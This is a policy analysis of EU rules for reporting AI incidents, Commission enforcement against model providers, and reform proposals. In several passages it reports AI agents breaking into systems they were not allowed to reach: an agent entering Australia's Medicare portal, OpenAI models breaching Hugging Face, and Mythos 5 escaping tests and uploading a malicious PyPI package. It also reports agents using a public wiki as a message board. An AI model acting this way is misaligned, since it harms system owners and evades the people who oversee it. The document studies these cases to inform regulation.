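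Two of the deadlines depend on arguable definitions. If stopping card payments for six hours was serious but not "irreversible", the provider has five days to report instead of two, though a cautious provider would report within two anyway. The Cyber Resilience Act counts a flaw as actively exploited when a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. An agent that went too far while trying to help the bank does not obviously fit that description, but the flaw is just as dangerous to the software's other customers.

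The deadlines also start at different times. The bank's GDPR deadline runs from when it learns of the data breach, and its four-hour DORA deadline runs from when it classifies the incident. The provider's deadline under the Code starts only when the provider learns that its model was involved. If the bank waited a week before telling the provider, the AI Office might not learn of the incident for twelve days, even though a hundred other companies could be running the same agent.

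### The proposed single reporting point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single portal for reporting cybersecurity incidents. The proposal is part of the wider Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI law that the EU adopted in July 2026. Companies would report once, and the portal would pass the information to each authority. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the portal would cover NIS2, DORA, the GDPR, the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU's laws on critical organisations and electronic identity.

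The AI Act is not on the list. In the example, the bank could report to both its supervisor and the data protection authority through one portal, but the AI provider would still have to report separately to the AI Office. Adding the AI Act would be a fairly modest change, because the Commission could keep the Code's deadlines and let providers file through the portal.

A single portal would simplify filing a report much more than deciding whether to file one. ENISA would run the portal and forward each report to the national authorities. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that the proposal keeps NIS2's existing triggers, contents and deadlines. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* welcomes the idea of a portal and describes the information current laws require as "similar but not identical". The bank's lawyers would still have to decide whether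 the incident was major under DORA and whether it put people at risk under the GDPR.

The Commission proposed relaxing the GDPR's rule on reporting data breaches. Organisations would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the authority, and would have to do so only if the risk to people was high. In the example, this would move the bank's deadline from Thursday to Friday morning.

CENTR, an association of European national internet domain registries, argues that the portal would mainly help a small number of companies, usually based outside the EU. It points out that a company normally reports only to authorities in the member state where it is established, even if it operates in many. This is a good objection to the claim that companies must report the same incident in 27 countries. But the Portuguese bank's problem is that several laws apply within one country. A national portal could solve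 much of that problem without ENISA.

Several governments also oppose a central portal. Agence Europe reported that they considered it complex and a possible risk to information systems and national security. The security concern is reasonable because a database of recent break-ins and unfixed flaws across Europe would be very useful to an attacker. In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set out a joint position in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). More than a dozen governments later supported a compromise from Cyprus, which then chaired the Council's meetings, under which ENISA would set up an information point on incident reporting. This might only tell companies where to report, which would simplify reporting much less than a central portal would.

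On 21 October, the Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position, as it announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position includes "a new approach" to reporting incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Council will next negotiate with Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). In May, Loyens & Loeff expected these negotiations to continue well into 2027 (*Digital Omnibus On AI*, 2026). Companies should therefore plan to report separately under each law for at least another year.

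### What late reporting costs

A reporting portal cannot help if the provider does not know that an incident has happened. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model that was researching public healthcare costs got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The model had found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password.

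The Australian government learned of this 84 days later. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) compiles the timeline from press reports and OpenAI's account. OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and tests after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal.

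About 58 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI noticed, and about 26 more before it told the agency. If the Code's five-day deadline had applied, it would have shortened the second period by roughly three weeks. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first. A deadline that runs from when a provider becomes aware of an incident can give providers a reason not to look very hard, which is a good reason to make the monitoring duty more specific than "appropriate".

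The direct harm seems to have been small. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI says the model accessed aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and both sides say there is no evidence that it reached personal records. But OpenAI took 84 days to warn the agency about a flaw that other intruders could have used to reach the same server.

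Delay also makes it harder to establish the facts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the model had written files to an internal server. OpenAI did not confirm this in its account, and investigators were still examining the claim in late September. Because companies can lose or overwrite such evidence, Samwald and colleagues ask providers to keep records before anything goes wrong.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Code's staged reports deal with this problem well, because a company can file the first one without explaining the cause.

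Australia was responsible for some of the delay. Staff read the email on 11 September, told the national cybersecurity agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also found delays in Canberra. A named security contact at each agency and a standard form for marking messages as urgent could have saved most of those 12 days.

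Neither the Act nor the Code requires a provider to tell an organisation that the provider's model has broken into its systems. A provider that follows the Code reports only to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The GDPR requires a provider to tell a customer whose data it handles, but an organisation targeted by an agent is usually not a customer. If a model broke into a Spanish hospital, the hospital might have to wait for the AI Office to pass on the warning. A simple duty to warn the victim within a day would probably help the hospital more than any change to the other deadlines.

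In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December.

### Watching users without reading everything

Monitoring customers can conflict with their privacy. Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day, of which 100 come from attackers. A filter that catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless requests will flag 95 attacks and about 10,000 harmless requests. If staff read everything it flags, more than 99% of what they read will come from innocent users and might include a bank's source code or a patient's records.

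Identity checks can reduce this problem. An attack-like request is less suspicious if it comes from a verified security team with permission to test the system, so staff need to read fewer such requests. But the provider then knows who is testing what. An outside company could check the documents and tell the provider only whether the person passed, which would at least keep passport scans out of the provider's files.

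The legal basis for logging is also somewhat uncertain. The GDPR lets an organisation process personal data if a law requires it, but Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention logs and the Code is voluntary. A provider would probably have to rely on its "legitimate interest" in preventing misuse, which it must weigh against the interests of its users. The balance could differ between a model that writes poems and one that writes working attacks. The AI Office and the data protection authorities could settle this with joint guidance on which records a provider may keep for each kind of model, and for how long.

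The Code leaves most of this open. It requires signatories to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, subject to other EU law, but sets no period for ordinary logs. A provider that deleted those logs after 30 days could not have investigated in mid-August something a customer's agent did on 18 June. However, privacy does not explain OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case, because the company was reviewing its own training and tests.

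Incident reports can also expose a provider's trade secrets. The analysis of causes must include the inputs that led to the incident and explain how any safeguards failed, which could help competitors and attackers. The AI Office must keep this information confidential. Providers may redact incident reports only as far as other EU law requires, so they cannot remove a passage merely because it is embarrassing.

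Providers have the most difficulty monitoring customers whose data they may not keep. Some banks and hospitals insist on "zero data retention", which prevents the provider from later reconstructing what its agent did. The customer could keep encrypted logs and hand over the relevant part after an incident. If the contract allows it, the provider could also run its filter while it processes each request and save only what the filter flags.

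Customer-held logs would work well for the Portuguese bank, which needs records for its supervisor anyway, but a criminal group posing as a security company would delete them. A provider could therefore reasonably offer zero retention to a supervised bank but refuse it to a new customer that wants the model's strongest attack abilities.

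## Enforcement and the discretion of the supervisor

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Until then, a provider that skipped a safety test or failed to report an incident faced little risk under the Act. The Commission can now demand information, test a model, require changes, take the model off the EU market and fine the provider. Under *Article 88*, only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it entrusts the work to the AI Office. A national authority concerned about a model can only ask the Commission to act.

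The powers apply wherever the provider has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Full enforcement does not start until August 2027 for models on the market before 2 August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This delay hardly affects restricted models such as Mythos, which came out in 2026. But the Commission treats later development of a model as part of the same lifecycle, so a provider that has kept updating a model from early 2025 could argue that it still has until 2027.

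### How a case would proceed

The procedure comes partly from the Act and partly from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which adds detailed rules to the Act and took effect on 10 August.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand the provider's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance | It must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines |
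| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model or appoint independent experts to do so | The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states |
| Structured dialogue | 91, 92 and 93 | Discuss the problem, and make the provider's commitments binding | Optional, and only the AI Office can start it |
| Measures | 93 | Require compliance or mitigation; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Necessary and appropriate" |
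| Fine | 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

The AI Office has no fixed order of steps to follow and can ask for information, access or measures with or without first holding a structured dialogue. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can also request information when the scientific panel of independent experts asks for it.

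Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the provider's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. Access can include the weights, the source code and everything the provider's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of the tests, so that the provider cannot see which attacks the testers tried and block only those.

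When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. This protects their independence but may leave few candidates, since organisations that test advanced models often do so for the providers.

Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission can request measures from a provider, which risks a fine if it ignores the request. The Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article sets no such condition for restricting or recalling a model, so on paper the Commission can have a model removed more easily than it can request a better filter. In practice, the EU principle of proportionality would normally require the Commission to try the filter first. A recall would also achieve little against an open-weight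 model.

Article 93 has another odd gap. It lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and EU representatives, but does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission could fine a developer that skipped adversarial tests of a flaw-finding model, but it would have to evaluate the model before requiring specific safeguards.

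The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the provider appears to have broken the Act. A provider might challenge such an order in court, because the Act's own articles on measures and fines do not mention interim measures.

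Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider can then see the Commission's file, though normally only named outside lawyers and experts may read the unredacted documents. For other measures, Article 94 applies the safeguards of EU product law, which normally give a company at least ten working days to respond. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

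### What the maximum fine means in practice

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to every company with a turnover below €500 million, so a small developer can lose a much larger share of its turnover than a large one. For example, the maximum is 15% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €100 million, but 3% (€600 million) for one with a turnover of €20 billion.

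The Omnibus softened this for AI systems but apparently not for models. It created a category of "small mid-cap" companies with fewer than 750 employees and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Their fines are capped at the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. Article 101 contains no such exception. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million could therefore face fines of up to €3 million for most breaches involving its security scanner, but up to €15 million for breaches involving the model inside it.

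For a large provider, losing access to the market may be a greater threat than the fine. If the €20 billion company earned a quarter of its turnover in the EU, all of it from one model, a restriction would cost it about €96 million a week in sales. Those losses would exceed the maximum fine after a little over six weeks.

### Whether companies now have fewer supervisors

The Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive competence over an AI system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. The AI Office has the same role for systems in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems.

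CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists several exceptions, including AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and systems used in law enforcement, border management, finance and the courts. It also mentions some high-risk systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies these as the biometric systems in point 2 of that list. But point 2 covers critical infrastructure, and biometrics are in point 1, so either the number or the description must be wrong. If the number is right, a national authority would supervise an AI safety component in a power grid even if the model's provider had built it.

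| Product | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the product under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Security scanner made by the model's provider | AI Office | AI Office |
| Security scanner made by another company on the same model | AI Office | National authorities |
| Credit-scoring tool made by the model's provider and used by a bank | AI Office | National financial supervisor |
| Medical device that contains the model | AI Office | National authorities for medical devices |

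The change helps large companies that build products on their own models. OpenAI or Mistral can deal with one office for many products instead of authorities in up to 27 countries. A small Spanish company that builds a scanner on someone else's model gains nothing, even though it has fewer lawyers to deal with regulators. Companies of both kinds are still supervised under the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act.

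National supervision is also developing slowly. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, which were due in August 2025, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The Spanish company may therefore find it harder to get an answer from its supervisor than OpenAI does.

The AI Office also has stronger powers over systems than over models. It can inspect the premises of a company whose AI system it supervises, and recover its costs if it finds a breach. Article 75c lets it impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. For models, Articles 91 to 93 do not provide for inspections of premises, and Article 101 mentions daily penalties without setting a rate. If a provider's chatbot and the model behind it caused the same incident,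 the AI Office might therefore prefer to investigate the chatbot.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Radiocor's *AI* put the number of companies at about 30.

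These requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In September the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received any. Its spokesperson did warn that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

In October, Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests to both companies, which covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient, according to the Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, restriction or recall under these powers, so the public record covers only the first step of the procedure.

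The AI Office has few people for the later steps. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Next Web later used the figure for the AI Office's whole enforcement team, but the narrower description is probably more accurate. Thirty-six evaluators for about 30 companies is little more than one each. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models. Tips from insiders could save the evaluators a lot of time, though reading them also takes staff time.

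ENISA's tests of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra add some technical capacity, but not necessarily enforcement. ENISA received Mythos 5 by agreement with Anthropic. The power to demand access belongs to the Commission under Article 92. Article 55 sets out providers' duties, although The Next Web presents the tests as an early example of regulators' powers under that article.

If ENISA finds something serious, the AI Office might have to repeat ENISA's tests before it could act on the findings, because the Commission can request mitigation only on the basis of an Article 92 evaluation. The Commission has not said which version of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing or what would follow a bad result.

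The question has already arisen in practice. The day before the Commission confirmed ENISA's access, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software.

### Where the outcome is hard to foresee

A provider can read the procedure in advance, but it can't tell what the Commission will consider "appropriate". Suppose criminals use a flaw-finding model to attack several hospitals. The AI Office could ask the provider for a better filter, which might take a week to build. It could instead ask the provider to admit only vetted users, in which case the provider could lose most of its customers. Or it could ask the provider to cut the model off from the internet, so that nobody could use it to scan live systems. Each measure would reduce the risk, and Article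 93 does not rank them.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, wants regulators to clarify which measures they could require, possibly including limits on internet access until a provider solves the problem. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also quotes his warning that a provider can say it has shut down the model and switched to another. The AI Office might then have to start a new evaluation, while the company kept the training methods that caused the problem.

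The Act is even harder to apply to incidents during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether it covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before release. Even if providers' duties begin during training, the Commission can't withdraw a model that was never on the market, so it would have to rely on mitigation measures and fines.

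Designation creates a different uncertainty, because the safety duties can apply to a very capable model before the Commission designates it. The Commission might designate a model in 2027 and ask why the developer did no safety tests in 2026. The developer could answer that it was not negligent, because no official test existed. That defence would be much weaker if the developer's own benchmark results had shown that the model was among the best in the world.

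Following the Code of Practice does not fully protect a company either. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount of a fine, so they can reduce a fine without ruling one out. The article does not specify the size of the reduction, so a company deciding whether to sign cannot know how much to expect. On a €200 million fine, a 10% reduction would save it €20 million and a 50% reduction €100 million.

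### Ways to make decisions easier to predict

The easiest improvement would be for the Commission to publish its decisions with reasons. The implementing regulation lets companies identify business secrets in a decision but does not require the Commission to publish the decision. Decisions to close a case would be especially useful, because they would show other providers which safeguards had been enough. The Commission would have to leave out details that could help attackers, such as the exact prompts that defeated a filter, but it could still explain why it had accepted vetted access for one model and demanded a stronger filter for another.

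Deadlines for the Commission would also help. The implementing regulation limits how long the provider has to reply but not how long the Commission may take to finish a case. The only outer limit is the limitation period for fines, normally five years from the breach. A request for information restarts that period, though the total is normally capped at ten years. A provider that broke the Act on 1 September 2026 could therefore be fined as late as September 2036, long after the model had gone out of use.

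The Commission could promise to decide within, say, three months of receiving a complete reply whether to open proceedings. But an understaffed office might close a difficult case to meet a short deadline. Pausing the deadline whenever the provider's answers are incomplete would at least prevent companies from benefiting from their own delay.

An advance opinion would give a provider an answer before release. The closest existing procedure is the structured dialogue. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a dialogue about possible measures, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. But only the AI Office can start the dialogue, so a careful company that wants reassurance has no right to request one.

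If the AI Office gave advance opinions, the company from the earlier example, whose model broke into 12% of test networks, could submit its results and its plan for vetted access. The AI Office would then say whether it would object on those facts. This would help the company greatly but take up much of the AI Office's staff time. If ten providers each asked for four opinions a year, and each opinion took four people five weeks, the work would take 800 person-weeks. A team of 36 has about 1,600 a year, so half of its time would go to companies that had volunteered for scrutiny, leaving less for those that had not. The AI Office could reduce the problem by charging a fee and limiting opinions to new levels of capability.

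Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under an authority's supervision, offer more limited reassurance. Under Article 57 of the Act, authorities cannot fine a participant that follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. Each member state must have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027, a deadline that the Omnibus extended. The AI Office may set up its own, with priority for small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps.

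The AI Office's sandbox is for AI systems under the Office's exclusive competence. A company could use it to test a scanner built on its own model, but the test would not clearly settle whether the model itself met Article 55. The Spanish company with a scanner built on someone else's model would have to use a national sandbox. The Commission could extend the AI Office's sandbox to dual-use models and use it to test safeguards against attacks on simulated hospitals.

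The objections to fixed limits also apply to the AI Office's decisions, because companies can stop just short of a limit and a list of dangers soon goes out of date. OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz as a message board. Few people drafting a list of prohibited behaviour in 2025 would have thought to include that.

These are much better arguments against fixed limits on danger than against fixed procedures. A duty to publish reasons or answer within three months would not stop the AI Office from acting against a new threat. Advance opinions carry some risk, since a provider could rely on one after users had found a far more dangerous way to use the model. They could follow the rule for closed cases, which the Commission can reopen if the systemic risk changes significantly or the provider gave it misleading information. A provider could then plan around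 a favourable answer but would have a reason to keep looking for new dangers.

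## Proposals for a clearer framework

Economists, scientific advisers, think tanks and AI companies have proposed changes to how Europe governs powerful AI models. Some want stronger enforcement of the AI Act, others want new rules alongside it, and Meta wants to remove the Act's chapter on general-purpose models.

Two hypothetical cases make the proposals easier to compare. In the closed case, an American company wants to sell Europeans access to a new model that can break into well-defended networks. In the open case, a laboratory with no office in the EU publishes the weights of a similar model online. Under current law, the American company decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and the Commission can intervene later. The laboratory may have the same duties, but Europe has few practical ways to enforce them and cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

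### A common framework with licences

In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) proposes an EU-wide framework for dual-use AI. It would define risk tiers and licensing regimes, and set common criteria for classifying AI systems with possible military or security uses. It would also harmonise export controls and member states' checks on end users. She uses "dual-use" in the civil-military sense, so the framework might not cover a model that helps fraudsters but has no use in defence.

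Today a company in Ireland can need a licence for a sale that its French competitor could make without one. Under common export criteria, both would face the same requirement, but member states would have to give up some control over security policy. They may well refuse, since, as Csernatoni notes, a group of governments led by France pushed for the AI Act to exclude national security.

Classifying models would be harder. She calls AI models "inherently dual use" because an algorithm that makes a factory more efficient can also be used on a battlefield. If that is true of every model, a company cannot tell from the label whether it needs a licence. Risk tiers could make this clear, but she sets no threshold and names no body to set one.

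Licences might also discourage the companies Europe wants to attract. Csernatoni acknowledges that fear of lengthy compliance already leads some start-ups to choose safer projects or move away. She considers a lack of money the bigger problem, citing figures that put AI venture capital in 2023 at $8 billion in the EU and $68 billion in the United States. The EU could limit the damage by requiring licences only for the few most capable models.

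In the closed case, the American company might have to get a licence before launching the model. That would make the procedure clear, but a licensing authority, rather than the company, would decide what counts as acceptable risk, and nobody could predict its decision without knowing what evidence it wanted. In the open case, the framework would change very little, because the laboratory doesn't need European permission to publish a file abroad and EU export controls do not cover models that enter the EU.

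### Stronger enforcement of existing law

*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that most of the necessary law already exists. The AI Act's duties on models with systemic risk apply to foreign providers and to open models, but the EU cannot yet make them effective. CEPS wants the AI Office to test models' hacking abilities itself rather than rely on developers' reports. It also proposes duties for platforms that distribute models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face.

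The six months in the title refer to how long open models supposedly take to catch up with closed ones. CEPS cites the Stanford AI Index, in which the best closed model led the best open one by only 3.3% on the Arena leaderboard. This is weak evidence about hacking ability because the leaderboard ranks models by users' votes. CEPS also cites Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks on which the success rate of AI agents rose from 5% to 96% in about two years, but this doesn't measure how far open models lag behind. If the lag is only three months, as the think tank CFG estimates, defenders would have even less time.

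DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, illustrates why CEPS wants to regulate platforms. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the weights, including from Hugging Face.

The think tank says that copies of models circulate through mirror sites and torrents. This is also an argument against its plan, because a criminal could still find a model after Hugging Face had removed it. The plan would have more effect on ordinary businesses, which are unlikely to look for software on a torrent site. Duties on platforms would therefore do more to keep hospitals from installing an untested model than to protect them from attackers who use one.

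The claim that most of the necessary law already exists is also less convincing for platforms than for developers. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to process notices of illegal content, which might include models offered in breach of the AI Act. But a duty to check every powerful model before hosting it would probably need new legislation.

AI Office tests of the closed model would provide independent evidence, but CEPS does not specify what result should stop a release. For the open model, CEPS's plan at least gives the authorities someone to contact, because Hugging Face is easier to reach than an unknown laboratory. Someone would still have to decide which files the platform must remove, and how quickly.

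Two groups that advise the Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, also want to keep and enforce the existing rules. In a joint statement on 16 November, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they recommend that lower-risk applications move faster, while high-risk, highly autonomous or "difficult-to-reverse" deployments face stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI independently of the companies and foreign actors that develop it.

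Reversibility is a useful criterion for dual-use models because it would let regulators demand stronger evidence before an open release than before a closed one, even for models with the same abilities. The advisers also want developers to learn from near misses, which the Code of Practice does not require providers to report separately. A duty to report them would be a small and fairly clear addition to the current rules.

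Human oversight is harder to turn into a clear rule. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) gives the example of a clerk who has 40 minutes to check a tool's ranking of 200 housing applicants, or 12 seconds per person, and cannot see how the tool ranked them. A security engineer who must approve every step an AI agent takes on a hospital network could be in the same position. An oversight requirement would be more predictable if it specified what the engineer must be able to see and stop.

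The advisers' criteria favour caution in both cases, especially the open one. But the abstract of their statement gives no pass mark for the tests and no way to make a foreign laboratory run them.

The Commission's own Action Plan takes a similar approach and, according to The Record, focuses on enforcing existing rules. All of this requires people who can test advanced models, and the AI Office has few. CFG's *AI preparedness* recommends hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, and points out that all its other recommendations depend on such expertise.

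More public testing could also mean more duplication. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that AI companies may have to go through several inconsistent access and evaluation processes, which would delay tools that defenders need. European, British and American authorities could reduce this duplication by accepting each other's results if they tested the same version of the model with the same safeguards.

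### Guaranteed access to foreign models

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) is mainly about Europe's dependence on other countries' models. The economist Monika Schnitzer convened its senior council, which includes the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager. The group took no money from companies, governments or EU institutions, and its industry experts had no vote. It does not present the strategy as a consensus document, so council members do not necessarily support every recommendation.

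The group warned that the EU risks becoming irrevocably dependent on "a handful of foreign governments and individuals", according to trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). The central aim of *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* is guaranteed access to frontier AI, which it defines as the most capable general-purpose systems available at a given time. Europe could build such systems or secure access to foreign ones, and the strategy concentrates on foreign systems because building them in Europe would cost so much. The group estimates that a serious attempt to catch up would cost about €800 billion in the first three years, according to Nič's *Evropa a špičková AI* (2026).

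An alliance of willing member states would use Europe's control over parts of the AI supply chain as leverage, above all the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, reports that the group also wants Europe's share of the world's AI data-centre capacity to rise from about 5% to 15% by 2030. If world capacity quadrupled by then, Europe would need twelve times its current capacity.

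ASML gives Europe leverage, but that leverage works slowly. The American government can cut off a model within hours, whereas refusing to sell new machines might take years to affect the supply of chips. The alliance would also need the support of the Dutch government, which decides on ASML's export licences, and the United States could retaliate by restricting the chips that European data centres need. A supporter could reply that the leverage is meant to prevent a cut-off, not reverse one, by giving Washington more to lose from another order like the one in June.

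For closed models, a guarantee of access would help a European grid operator plan only if it covered models that the provider restricts for safety reasons. Otherwise, the provider would still choose who could use a model capable of hacking. Including restricted models would require someone to decide which Europeans qualified for access.

Anyone can download an open model, so access to it is not the problem. The harder task is to protect hospitals from attackers who also have it. The strategy treats protection from AI-enabled shocks as a separate question from access. Guaranteed access to American models would help only to the extent that defenders could use them to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

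### A legal power to block unsafe releases

Anthropic has said it wants a transparent process, set out in law, for blocking unsafe releases. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he promised to admit "embedded evaluators" to the company. These outside teams would have desks, company laptops and nearly the same permissions as internal risk staff, and could publish what they found. He also asked the American government for an exemption from competition law so rival companies could coordinate on safety.

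Constantin points out that much of this has been binding in the EU since August 2025, and that Amodei's post does not mention Europe. That is fair for adversarial testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports, all of which Article 55 of the AI Act requires, but less accurate for the rest. Article 55 does not require companies to give outside evaluators a desk, slow down their research or coordinate with competitors, and it does not exempt companies that coordinate from competition law.

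EU law also grants only part of the blocking power that Anthropic wants. The Commission can restrict or recall a model, but lawyers disagree about whether it can act before release. A statute could settle this by naming the authority, the evidence it needs, its deadline and the route of appeal. Anthropic has an obvious interest in such a process after losing two models to a private letter from the Commerce Department. Its European customers share that interest, since they could neither foresee nor contest the letter.

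A full process might be too slow if a serious danger came to light just before or after a release. The statute could allow an emergency order that expired after, say, 14 days unless a court confirmed it. Companies would still face some uncertainty, but they would know how long it could last.

This would make the procedure in the closed case much more predictable. But unless the statute also defined "unsafe", it would only move the decision from the company to a public authority. In the open case, a European order could not stop the laboratory from publishing the weights abroad.

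### Removing the general-purpose rules

Meta (2025) answered the Commission's call for evidence on the Digital Omnibus by asking the EU to pause the whole AI Act and to remove, rather than rewrite, Chapter V, which contains the rules on general-purpose models. It considered the chapter's faults too deep for guidance or targeted reform to fix. Its paper, headed "Meta Submission" and dated 14 October 2025, appears in the German parliament's lobby register. Lawmakers did not follow Meta's advice in the 2026 Omnibus.

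Meta argues that the compute threshold measures spending, not harm. A huge translation model may be harmless, while a small model trained for influence operations could be dangerous. The company also complains that Article 55 requires testing under "standardised protocols" that do not exist. Meta says compliance costs millions of euros per model release and takes tens of full-time technical staff, but it does not show how it reached these figures.

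The complaint about missing test standards is reasonable, and companies that support the Act share it. But the example of the small dangerous model supports covering more models rather than removing the rules.

Meta would instead regulate how people use AI, and rely on existing laws such as those on data protection, consumer protection and product safety. This can work for a bank that scores borrowers, because regulators can inspect the bank and revoke its licence, but it works badly for a criminal gang that attacks hospitals. Although hacking is already illegal, the police usually respond after the attack and often cannot reach people abroad. For models with strong hacking ability, the provider is often the only law-abiding party that can prevent the harm.

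The paper also claimed that the systemic risks that prompted the rules had not materialised. That was easier to argue in October 2025 than it is now, because in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without a criminal directing them.

Removing Chapter V would mean that neither the American company nor the foreign laboratory had any duty under the AI Act to test its model before release. This would be simpler and more predictable than the other proposals, but it would remove the Act's main protection against dual-use models. Meta would benefit directly, since it develops general-purpose models and has refused to sign the Code of Practice.

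### The proposals side by side

In the table, "open" means that the proposal leaves the matter for someone to decide later.

| Question | Csernatoni | CEPS | Ethics Advice Mechanism (abstract) | *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (access aim) | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers coverage? | Risk tiers and possible military or security use | The AI Act's present test for systemic risk | Risk, autonomy and difficulty of reversal | Being among the most capable general-purpose systems | An "unsafe" release, with the definition open | The use of a system, not the model behind it |
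| Who grants access? | Open | The provider, as now | Open | Foreign providers, under a guarantee | The provider, as now | The provider, as now |
| What must happen before release? | Possibly a licence | Present duties, plus tests by the AI Office | Stronger tests and safeguards for riskier deployments | Open | Outside evaluation, with a legal power to block | No AI Act duties on the model |
| What needs monitoring? | Capabilities, possible harms and end users | Hacking ability and distribution platforms | Incidents and near misses | Open | Safety work, through embedded evaluators | High-risk uses |
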